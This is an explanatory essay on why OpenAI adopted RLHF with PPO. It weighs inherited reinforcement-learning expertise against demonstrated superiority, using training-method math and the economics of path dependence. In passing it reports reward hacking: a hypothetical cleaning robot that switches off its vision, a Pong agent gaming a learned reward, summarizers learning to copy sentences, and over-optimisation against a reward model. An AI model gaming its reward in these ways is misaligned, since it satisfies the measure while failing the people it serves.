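# Why OpenAI and Anthropic aligned language models with reinforcement learning: inherited expertise or demonstrated superiority

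## The training methods in dispute and what path dependence means

A language model is a neural network trained on a large part of the public internet to predict what text comes next. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. People compare the model's answers, and a second model learns from those comparisons to score any answer. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. OpenAI published the standard method in January 2022 under the name InstructGPT, ten months before it released ChatGPT. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers in 2021, also trained its assistants with RLHF.

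The small group behind the method had used it on simulated robots and Atari games before they turned to language. They may have chosen it because they already had the skills, code and plans, or because reinforcement learning beat the alternatives. Both explanations can be partly true, and the mix can differ from one part of RLHF to the next, so it matters exactly what the alternatives were and what would count as inheritance.

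### From a base model to an assistant

A base model has been trained only to predict text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement of InstructGPT, blamed much of the trouble with GPT-3, the base model OpenAI was then selling, on its having learned to predict the next word on a web page, which differs from doing what a user wants. When OpenAI gave it the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3 replied with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, since a web page with one such line may well be a list of them. A larger base model can have the same problem. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in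 2006 was" to a base model with 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and calendar trivia.

Some notation helps from here on. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer and $y_t$ for its $t$-th token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, is $\pi$. It gives an answer the probability

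$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Every method below tries to get better answers about the moon landing out of this distribution.

**Prompting** leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The user places a few example instructions, each followed by a good answer, before the request, so that the most likely continuation is an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a prompted GPT-3 as one of their baselines in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Two of them each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team kept the one that produced GPT-3's highest-scoring answers.

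**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** starts with a person who writes a good answer to the moon-landing prompt. The model then trains to imitate it by minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters, $D_{\text{demo}}$ for the prompts with human-written answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over them. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each token the person wrote, given the tokens before it. The base model was trained on the same objective with different text, so anyone who can train a language model can do SFT. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors and some 13,000 prompts for this stage. After one pass through the data, the model began to get worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, yet further passes, up to sixteen,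 still improved how people rated its answers. Even within SFT, how well a model imitates demonstrations is evidently an imperfect measure of how well it answers.

**Filtered fine-tuning** takes its examples from a model. For the moon-landing prompt, an existing model might generate eight answers, which people rate before SFT is run on only the best. The loss is the one above, with $D_{\text{demo}}$ replaced by a set of highly rated samples. The model learns nothing from the rejected answers because they never enter the loss. OpenAI offered models trained with its version, FeedME, to paying customers. Lambert uses "rejection sampling" to mean generating answers, scoring them and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring ones, while other writers use the term for best-of-n, which involves no fine-tuning.

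### The reward model and best-of-n

Best-of-n and RLHF both need a **reward model**, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a supervised model by removing its last layer, the one that turns internal activity into next-token predictions, and training it to produce a score. The training data came from contractors who ranked between $K = 4$ and $K = 9$ answers to the same prompt. Each ranking yields $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, between 6 and 36 of them, and in each pair there is a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The assumption linking scores to choices is

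$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

with $r_\theta$ the reward model and $\theta$ its parameters. Two answers with equal scores are a coin toss. A gap of 1 means that a person should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88 percent. Training looks for the scores that make the contractors' actual choices most probable:

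$$L_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the set of human comparisons. Only differences between scores matter, so a constant added to all of them changes nothing.

In the InstructGPT work, reward models predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor's choices did. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72 percent of the time, and those of other contractors 70 percent of the time. The reward model therefore gets more than one pair in four wrong, and a method that optimizes hard for its score will also optimize for its mistakes.

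**Best-of-n** uses the reward model with no further training of the language model. Sample $n$ answers to the moon-landing prompt and show the user the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_i}\, r_\theta(x, y_i), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x).$$

Every request now requires generating and scoring $n$ answers. This extra computation hardly matters for a research comparison, but it matters a great deal for a product with many users.

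### RLHF with PPO

**RLHF** builds the preference for high scores into the model itself. The model $\pi_\phi$ starts as a copy of the supervised model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ and trains to maximise

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

In this formula, $D$ is a set of prompts, which need no human labels. The model in training, $\pi_\phi$, generates the answers $y$, so they change as it changes. The average of the log ratio over those answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The objective is therefore expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so a larger $\beta$ penalizes moving away from the starting model more heavily.

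In an example with made-up numbers, $\beta = 0.1$ and one answer about the moon landing has a reward of 2.0. The model in training has become about 22,000 times more likely than the starting model to write that answer, a log ratio of 10, so its net value is $2.0 - 1.0 = 1.0$. A plainer answer has a reward of 1.5 and a log ratio of 2, which gives it a higher net value of 1.3. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which a model finds answers that the reward model overrates. In their main models they also mixed in some ordinary text prediction to keep the assistant from losing skills that GPT-3 had.

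The objective does not say how to climb it. For that OpenAI used **proximal policy optimization (PPO)**, an algorithm from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It works in a loop:

1. The current model, frozen for the moment as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The KL penalty comes off token by token, so every token carries a small cost and the last one also carries the score. Call the resulting reward at token $t$ $u_t$.
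3. A further network, the value network $V$, predicts from the prompt and the text so far, $s_t$, how much reward is still to come. Comparing prediction with outcome gives each token an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which is positive if things went better than expected after that token.
4. The model takes several training steps on this batch. Then the batch goes in the bin and the loop starts again.

The advantage in step 3 is calculated from one-step prediction errors, $\delta_t = u_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Suppose the value network predicts a total of 0.5 halfway through the model's sentence about astronauts, and 0.8 after the word "rocket". The error is about $+0.3$, minus the small drift penalty for that token, so "rocket" becomes more likely in that position. PPO also adds later errors, with weights that shrink with distance, $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2}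 + \dots$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The general formula also discounts future reward, but Lambert notes that RLHF for language models normally switches this off. The value network learns alongside the model by reducing the squared error of its predictions.

What distinguishes PPO from its predecessors is the update in step 4. Let $\rho_t = \pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)$, the factor by which a token's probability has changed since the batch was new. PPO maximises

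$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function keeps $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. If "rocket" had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 adds nothing. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms makes this limit one-sided. When a token's probability has moved the wrong way, the loss still counts in full, and the update pushes the probability back.

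PPO's clip and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both limit how far the model moves. The clip keeps each update close to the previous version of the model, but after a thousand updates the model can still end up far from where it started. The KL penalty holds the model near the supervised model it started from throughout the run. This penalty is part of the objective, which algorithms other than PPO can also maximise.

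PPO is also resource-intensive. Lambert counts four networks: the model in training, the frozen reference copy, the reward model and the value network. REINFORCE, an older method, needs no value network. It can instead compare an answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt, and it gives every token in an answer the same credit.

Schulman and colleagues originally tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, not text. On seven robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best run 1, clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The best of several KL-based alternatives averaged 0.74, and the same objective without clipping or a KL penalty averaged minus 0.39, worse than random behaviour. PPO learned fastest in 30 of 49 Atari games, but ACER, a more complicated algorithm, had the highest final score in 28, against 19 for PPO. These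 results were good evidence for PPO as a simple general-purpose algorithm for robots and games. But the robot comparison used networks with two layers of 64 units and exact rewards from a simulator. In 2017, nobody had asked whether clipping was also worth using for a large pretrained model with a learned reward.

### Three parts that can come apart

"Reinforcement learning" in this debate covers at least three things that a laboratory could adopt separately: a reward learned from comparisons, on-policy data (answers that the current version of the model writes during training), and the PPO update, with its clipping and value network.

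| Method | Reward learned from comparisons | On-policy data | PPO update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | no | no | no |
| Supervised fine-tuning | no | no | no |
| Filtered fine-tuning, once | only if a reward model does the filtering | no, one batch from an earlier model | no |
| Filtered fine-tuning, in rounds | only if a reward model does the filtering | nearly | no |
| Best-of-n | yes | no, since nothing trains on the samples | no |
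| RLHF with REINFORCE | yes | yes | no |
| RLHF with PPO | yes | yes | yes |

The middle column is a matter of degree. When researchers repeat filtered fine-tuning in rounds, sampling from the newest model each time, the training data is never more than one round out of date. PPO takes several steps on each batch, so its data is slightly stale too. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model were also off-policy because they covered answers from supervised models, although Ouyang and colleagues say that researchers can collect new comparisons on the latest model and repeat the cycle. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which arrived in 2023, trains on comparisons without a separate reward model or any sampling.

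This makes it hard to interpret the most natural experiment, which compares a PPO model with an SFT model. If the PPO model wins, any of the three parts may be the reason. The extra human work may also be the reason, because the reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts that the SFT model did not train on. If PPO beat best-of-n, that would be some evidence about the effect of training on samples rather than choosing among them. If it beat repeated rounds of filtered fine-tuning with the same reward model and budget, that would come much closer to showing that the reinforcement learning algorithm itself was useful.

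### What economists mean by path dependence

If OpenAI used PPO because it had already developed the algorithm, it is still an open question whether that choice was a mistake. Economists have debated similar questions since the 1980s, mostly using the layout of typewriter keyboards as their example.

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Paul David (1985), an economic historian at Stanford, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including accidents, can have an important influence on its outcome. His example was the typewriter keyboard. In the years around 1870, Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, kept rearranging the keys of his writing machine so that the typebars would jam less often, and Remington's mechanics finished the layout in 1873. By the 1880s there were machines with no typebars to jam, and some of them had a more sensible keyboard,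 whose home row held ten letters sufficient for over 70 percent of English words. Yet the industry was settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s, even though it had begun the 1880s without a great head start, with perhaps 5,000 machines in the United States.

David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. A typewriter was then worth more if typists knew its layout, a condition David called technical interrelatedness. Each new QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase, and each new machine made the skill more worth learning, which gave the larger system economies of scale. The investment in training was also close to irreversible. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could change their keys at little cost, so they adapted the machines to the typists. The same asymmetry could hold in a research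 laboratory, where anyone can copy a published algorithm but few can make it work. David went further and said that the market had standardised too early, on the "wrong system".

W. Brian Arthur, also at Stanford, supplied the model. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined two technologies, A and B, and two equally common kinds of adopter who arrive in random order. One kind naturally leans towards A. Its payoff is $a + r\,n_A$ from choosing A and $b + r\,n_B$ from choosing B, where $a > b$, $n_A$ and $n_B$ count earlier adopters, and $r$ is how much each earlier adoption improves a technology. If $r$ is positive, this adopter deserts A as soon as

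$$n_B - n_A > \frac{a-b}{r}.$$

The people who lean towards B have a similar limit on the other side. The lead of one technology over the other moves up and down at random until it crosses one of the two limits. After that everyone picks the leader, whatever their taste, and the lead can only grow. If $r$ is negative, as when a popular technology bids up the price of its inputs, the limits push the process back towards the middle and the technologies share the market. The better-known version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), stresses that the winner need not be the efficient choice. For the historian, the dominance of a technology that improves with use is therefore poor evidence that it was better to begin with.

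Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, a reply from 1995, objected that the word was covering three different claims. They sorted them into degrees:

- **First degree.** An early choice has lasting effects, and nothing is lost by it. Somebody parts their hair on the left once and does so for life.
- **Second degree.** The choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that when it was made. There is something to regret and no error to correct.
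- **Third degree.** The choice is worse, and a better one was known and feasible, then or now. People fail to take it anyway.

Only the third degree involves a mistake that someone could have corrected, and Liebowitz and Margolis thought that convincing cases were missing. They had disputed the evidence against QWERTY in an earlier paper. They argued that video recorders, another favourite example, were actually a counterexample. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but that lead counted for little once VHS offered longer recording times, which buyers cared about. By mid-1979, VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one.

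They also argued from incentives. In one of Arthur's own examples, the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B overtakes A once enough people have joined. An owner of B who foresees this can pay early adopters to choose it. They calculated that, with a hundred adopters, B's owner could afford to spend up to 2,090 on such payments and A's owner only 1,450. On this argument, lock-in to A requires people who know enough to see that B is better but for some reason do not profit from knowing it.

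David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, argued that the three degrees of path dependence are of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defined path dependence as a property of contingent, irreversible processes, a definition that leaves out efficiency. Both David and the proponents of the three degrees accept that history can decide an outcome without making it a bad one. The degrees are still useful here because the claim that the labs used what they knew needs different evidence from the claim that they should have used something else.

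Unlike the typewriter market, a laboratory does not have to coordinate millions of typists. A research director who learns that filtered fine-tuning works as well as PPO can change the plan the next day, and the company keeps the savings, so a laboratory is less likely to persist in an error it knows about. Discovering the error is harder. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which every trial of a technology both improves it and reduces the uncertainty about its merits, so the neglected option remains undeveloped and its merits remain uncertain. They also identify a claim that no evidence can settle, which is that the abandoned path would have been better by now if it had received the same investment. Critics of PPO can always say this about whatever OpenAI did not develop. They might be right, but the argument is weak without a later experiment in which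 somebody did develop the alternative.

### A slightly worse method wins

Suppose a research group can run each project with method P or method Q. A project produces a result worth 10 with P and 11 with Q. The first project with each method costs 8. Each project then lowers the cost of the next one with the same method by 1, to a minimum of 4, because code, staff and habits carry over.

A group with no history picks Q, which nets 3 against P's 2. But for a group that has already done two projects with P on some other problem, the next P project costs only 6, so P nets 4 and Q nets 3. This group rationally picks P, and with further projects P's net rises to 5 and then 6, while Q's stays at 3. P's lead has grown from 1 to 3, though nobody has learned anything about which method is better.

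| New projects completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total net value, always P | 4 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 27 | 33 | 39 | 45 |
| Total net value, always Q | 3 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 32 | 39 | 46 |

Whether the group made a mistake depends on how many projects it runs and what it knew. P is the right choice for six projects or fewer, even though Q is the better method. Q would have produced more value over eight or more. If nobody could have known that a Q result was worth 11, the loss is second-degree. If the group knew this, expected to run twenty projects and still stayed with P, the loss is third-degree. If a Q result were worth 10, the same as a P result, the group's history would still have led it to P, but there would be nothing to regret.

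Besides making results easier to get, experience with a method may also improve them, as in Arthur's model. Even an honest comparison is then misleading, because it tests a refined P against a first attempt at Q.

### Four tests

Applying this to OpenAI and Anthropic means answering four factual questions separately for the learned reward, on-policy data and PPO.

1. **Were several methods viable?** If only one method could have produced a usable assistant, the group's past might explain who got there first, but it would not explain what they built. The strongest evidence would be another method that worked at the time, on similar models.
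2. **Did early work lower the cost of continuing?** Shared code, trained staff, contractors who already knew the task and a reward model left over from the last project would all count. A shared enthusiasm for reinforcement learning would count for less, unless it changed what was cheap to do.
3. **Did the choice outlast its reasons?** QWERTY survived the end of jamming typebars. The counterpart would be a laboratory that kept PPO after its original grounds had lapsed. A laboratory that dropped PPO once something simpler did the job would be evidence against lock-in.
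4. **Was the result worse than an available alternative?** A choice can be thoroughly path-dependent and still as good as anything on offer. Showing otherwise takes a comparison with equal data, equal compute and equal care, and the date matters: an alternative that people discovered in 2023 was not available to anyone in 2020.

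## The case that OpenAI's skills and code decided the choice

OpenAI was a reinforcement learning laboratory before it was a language model company. In November 2015, before the laboratory had really started, its founders hoped to build an AI that would see the pixels on a screen, control the keyboard and mouse, and learn end to end until it could help with any task. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, recalled this in 2026 in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. John Schulman, another founder, was then finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, where he had become a pioneer of deep reinforcement learning, which applies reinforcement learning to large neural networks. He told Kara Manke, of the university's news service, that he came to it through robotics. Each demonstration in his lab needed a lot of separate engineering. Deep learning had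 just started to work well for vision, and reinforcement learning looked like the way to bring it to robots.

Reinforcement learning tools soon followed. Schulman's dissertation included trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the direct ancestor of PPO, as Chauhan, host of the podcast *TalkRL*, noted when interviewing him. Brockman and Schulman were two of Gym's seven authors. Gym, a 2016 software package, gave researchers a standard interface to games and simulated robots. In 2017 OpenAI released Baselines, a public collection of reinforcement learning code that included PPO. OpenAI then ran PPO at very large scale on the team video game Dota 2, and the resulting system beat the world champions in April 2019.

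Safety researchers who would soon work at OpenAI used the same vocabulary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Schulman wrote with Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and three others, discussed accidents largely as failures of reinforcement learning agents. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which might switch off its own vision if it were rewarded for seeing no mess.

Someone with this training would see GPT-3 as an agent without a reward function. Schulman described the problem to Chauhan in nearly those terms. A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward. Benchmarks supply one in code, but outside a simulator a person has to judge whether what the AI did was good. On this view, OpenAI had already built the rest of the system and needed human feedback to supply the reward. The group would have chosen reinforcement learning whatever the merits of supervised fine-tuning,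 because that was how it thought about getting a system to do anything.

### From backflips to Reddit posts

The learned reward came first, from work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and people picked the clip in which better things happened. From these choices, a network learned to assign a reward to each moment. It used the formula later adopted for InstructGPT's reward model, but compared the summed rewards of two clips rather than the single scores of two answers. The agent trained on the learned reward while people continued to compare its latest clips. After 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot could do repeated backflips, although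 nobody had written a reward function for them.

The team used TRPO for the robots and A2C, a variant of a DeepMind algorithm, for the Atari games. It did not use PPO, whose paper appeared a month later. Christiano and colleagues wrote that any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm could do the job. They preferred policy gradient methods, the family that includes TRPO, A2C and PPO, because these work well when the reward keeps changing as people answer more questions. They took settings that already worked on ordinary reinforcement learning tasks and adjusted only TRPO's exploration bonus. They also ran the experiments through Gym. The team therefore clearly inherited its methods in 2017, but it inherited a family of algorithms rather than PPO itself.

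OpenAI began using PPO to learn from human preferences when it moved to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, to continue stories in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Their first sentence says they want to "apply reinforcement learning to complex tasks defined only by human judgment," and their abstract calls language a key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe in the real world. This is some of the best evidence in the papers that the choice of reinforcement learning was inherited. A group choosing freely among training methods would more naturally start with the language model and ask what might improve it. Ouyang and colleagues did start there in the 2022 InstructGPT paper, but by then OpenAI already had a method to reuse.

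Ziegler and colleagues used PPO2, the version of PPO in OpenAI's Baselines, with four passes over each batch, no discounting of future reward, and default values for the other settings. The design and defaults came from software that OpenAI colleagues had written for games and robots, whether Ziegler's team imported the code or rewrote it around a language model. They did not compare PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm. They checked the optimizer only on an artificial task with a known reward, for which they could estimate the best possible policy. With the same amount of training as in their main experiments, PPO fell well short of that policy, although longer training closed most of the gap.

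OpenAI's researchers knew of alternatives to reinforcement learning. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) cites a chatbot project that collected people's suggestions for what the system should have said and used them for further supervised training. It also cites dialogue research in which rewards were learned from people and then smoothed so that supervised learning could use them. Neither was an established way to build a general assistant, but they showed in 2019 that human feedback could be used without PPO.

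A belief inherited from the 2017 experiments made OpenAI's work on language models harder. In those experiments, an agent whose reward came only from early clips could behave bizarrely. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the volleys went on forever. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains. Ziegler and colleagues at first believed this was also true for text, so they built a system that simultaneously sampled text, sent it to labelers, retrained the reward model and ran PPO. A bug in any part broke the whole system, and the team often had to run the parts separately to find it. The continuous feedback made no difference for the style tasks. It seemed to help with summaries, but the fast turnaround made it hard to check the labelers' work. The team failed to notice that labelers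 were rewarding copied sentences, and the models learned to copy.

The next project stopped having people judge samples while PPO ran. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected comparisons in large batches and retrained their models between batches, though PPO still trained on fresh samples from the current model. The group had carried a practice from games into a domain where it fitted less well, had trouble with it, and dropped it within about a year. They could presumably have dropped PPO too if they had seen a reason to.

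They did not revisit the choice of algorithm when its original justification went away. Christiano and colleagues had preferred policy gradients because the reward changed during training, but with a frozen reward model it no longer does. Policy gradients also suit text because the reward arrives only when the answer is finished, and one cannot differentiate through a choice of words. But the simpler REINFORCE can handle both conditions too.

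Stiennon and colleagues otherwise describe their approach as similar to the one from 2019. They used bigger models, began from a supervised model, worked more closely with the labelers, and gave the value network its own parameters. They made the last change after finding that when the value network shared parameters with the pretrained language model, early updates to the value estimates could damage the language model. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the work "follows directly from our previous work on learning from human feedback."

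| | Games and robots, 2017 | Style and summaries, 2019 | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | A2C and TRPO | PPO | PPO | PPO |
| What people compared | two clips | four texts | two summaries | four to nine answers |
| Starting point of the policy | untrained network | mostly pretrained GPT-2 | supervised model | supervised model |
| KL penalty | no | yes | yes | yes |
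| When people gave feedback | throughout training | throughout, or all beforehand | in batches | in batches |

The last two columns hardly differ. Ouyang and colleagues say that their methodology follows that of the 2019 and 2020 papers. They mainly changed the task, from summarizing Reddit posts to following customers' instructions. *WebGPT* (2021), by Reiichiro Nakano and seventeen colleagues, also used earlier methods, this time to train a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. Schulman, one of the seventeen, told Chauhan that the methodology was fairly standard and that the team had adapted it from earlier work on human preferences.

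OpenAI's papers came out faster over time, which is consistent with each new project taking less work. The first language paper came 27 months after the backflip paper, and the summarization paper came 12 months after that. OpenAI then published three more projects using the same method in about a year and a half, on summarizing books, answering questions from the web and following instructions. Reusing the method is only one possible reason for the faster pace, since the language models were also getting much better and the teams had grown from eight authors to about twenty.

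### Who carried the recipe

The table lists everyone who co-wrote at least two of the four human feedback papers. It also includes a column for the PPO paper for comparison, which is why Schulman is listed.

| Author | PPO, 2017 | Games and robots, 2017 | Style and summaries, 2019 | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dario Amodei | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
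| Jeff Wu | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Alec Radford | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Tom Brown | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| Jan Leike | – | yes, at DeepMind | – | – | yes |
| Daniel Ziegler | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Nisan Stiennon | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Long Ouyang | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Ryan Lowe | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| John Schulman | yes | – | – | – | yes |

The continuity is strongest between 2019 and 2020, when six of the summarization paper's nine authors had also worked on its predecessor. Only four of InstructGPT's twenty authors came from the summarization paper, but all four are among InstructGPT's nine primary authors, and Lowe was one of its two team leads. Christiano is the only person on all four papers.

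The first column fits poorly with the simplest version of the inheritance story, in which PPO's inventors looked for a use for it. Of PPO's five authors, only Radford was on the 2019 and 2020 papers. He is also the first author of the GPT-2 paper, so he brought at least as much knowledge of language models as of reinforcement learning. Wu and Amodei, who worked with him on the 2019 paper, were also GPT-2 authors. The team that first used PPO on a language model at OpenAI therefore included three of GPT-2's six authors but only one of PPO's five.

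The people with the deepest reinforcement learning background became involved later. Schulman and Christopher Hesse, both authors of Baselines, helped write *WebGPT*. *WebGPT* also thanks Oleg Klimov, another author of PPO, for helpful discussions. Schulman told Chauhan that he was not a core contributor to InstructGPT and helped more with "getting the RL infrastructure" in place and with some details of the training. So when OpenAI moved from summaries to instructions, it could draw on specialist help that a group starting from supervised fine-tuning might not have had, or needed.

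Most of the infrastructure in the earlier work had little to do with PPO. GPT-2 was still in development when the 2019 project began, so the project's engineers had to build their own systems for training large language models. Ziegler and colleagues thank Scott Gray for help with low-precision training, which speeds up arithmetic by using fewer digits, and staff at Scale AI, a data-labeling company, for work on data collection. The team also had to learn what could go wrong, which they could not have done just by downloading PPO2. In one case, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty overnight, while the team was asleep. The labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so by morning the model produced only sexually explicit text.

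Much of this investment would have been just as useful for a different method. Filtered fine-tuning needs reliable labelers and a system for training large models, and best-of-n needs the reward model as well. Only the PPO code, its settings and the skill of keeping a run stable were specific to reinforcement learning. This weakens the argument that past investment decided the choice, because finishing the 2020 summarization project made both PPO and the alternatives easier to use afterward. Schulman told Chauhan that the quality of the human data often matters more than details of the algorithm.

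### A failed prototype and a late convert

Christiano described his part in the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He first posted about training AI from human evaluations in 2015, two years before he worked full-time at OpenAI. When he started there in 2017, he considered showing only that an agent could learn from a practical amount of feedback generated by a program. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using human feedback from the start would be more compelling.

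He then planned a version with language models for the first half of 2018. In mid-2017 Radford helped him build a prototype with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for text before transformers such as GPT. The results did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI at about that time, was even more convinced that they should work on language. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models, and it finished its first project in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. By Christiano's account, the group then polished the result until it seemed ready for production, and Lowe ended up leading the effort to deploy it. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Leike took over the team.

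The failed prototype counts against the idea that skills and code were enough. In the summer of 2017, OpenAI had Schulman's algorithms, the Baselines code, a working method for learning rewards from people, and a PPO co-author, Radford, who was willing to help. It still could not do anything with text that was worth scaling up. The difference by 2019 was a better language model. But the episode also shows how committed the group was to reinforcement learning. After the disappointing result, it kept the method and waited for a better model, and Christiano mentions no attempt in those years to test whether another kind of training would have made better use of the feedback.

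It is harder to be sure how early language was the goal. Christiano and colleagues ended their 2017 paper by looking forward to "practical applications of deep RL to complex real-world tasks," with no mention of language models. That does not contradict the later account, since researchers do not publish all their plans, and Radford's co-authorship of the 2019 paper is consistent with that account. But the evidence for a plan in 2017 to work on language models is mostly what one participant recalled more than five years later.

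Schulman took a different route. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that GPT-2 had left him unsure whether language models would revolutionize everything, and that he changed what he and his team were working on only after GPT-3, in 2020. Speaking to Manke, he credited the OpenAI safety team with the 2017 paper and the summarization work that followed, and said he decided to "jump on the bandwagon" around the time GPT-3 finished training. He had told Chauhan much the same before ChatGPT came out, so he probably didn't tidy up the story after ChatGPT succeeded.

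If Schulman's account is right, other people at OpenAI first applied PPO, which he had invented, to language models, and he joined them once it worked. He did bring an older ambition with him. He told Chauhan that WebGPT was partly inspired by World of Bits, a very early OpenAI project that tried to train agents to use a web browser from raw pixels. OpenAI had shelved it for a few years because it was much too early. The safety researchers were another source of ideas. The acknowledgements in *WebGPT* credit Christiano and Beth Barnes with suggesting the project, and Amodei with suggesting work on factual inaccuracy. By 2022 the two lines of work had merged. Schulman described instruction following to Patel as OpenAI's flagship reinforcement learning effort, because the instruction-following models were the ones going into production.

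In the comments under his essay, Christiano told a critic that RLHF would have happened without his group. He gave the example of Schulman, who was focused on reinforcement learning, had moved to language models because of GPT-3, and would pretty obviously have done "this or something else equally good." The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and worked in the same laboratory, so his example was weak evidence of what unconnected people would have done. Christiano also had a reason to play down his influence, since he was answering the charge that his work had sped up dangerous AI. But if he was right, Schulman's choice was predictable because he specialized in reinforcement learning, which supports the view that OpenAI's use of RLHF came from inherited expertise.

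Schulman told Patel in 2024 that, without reinforcement learning, one could have come pretty close to ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 in several rounds, with people editing the model's own outputs each time. He said a single round on purely human-written answers would probably not have been enough, and that the repeated version looks a bit more like reinforcement learning anyway. He was speaking in hindsight, but the fact that an algorithm's inventor thinks people could have managed without it makes it more plausible that history played a part in its use.

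### The algorithm, the recipe and the idea

The evidence that OpenAI inherited its methods is strongest for PPO. OpenAI's language researchers took the algorithm from the company's own PPO2 code, kept most of the defaults, and reused it from one project to the next. They did not compare it with a simpler algorithm when they first adopted it. PPO2 was public, so any other laboratory could have downloaded it, but other laboratories lacked GPT-3 and several years of practice at getting the whole training setup to work.

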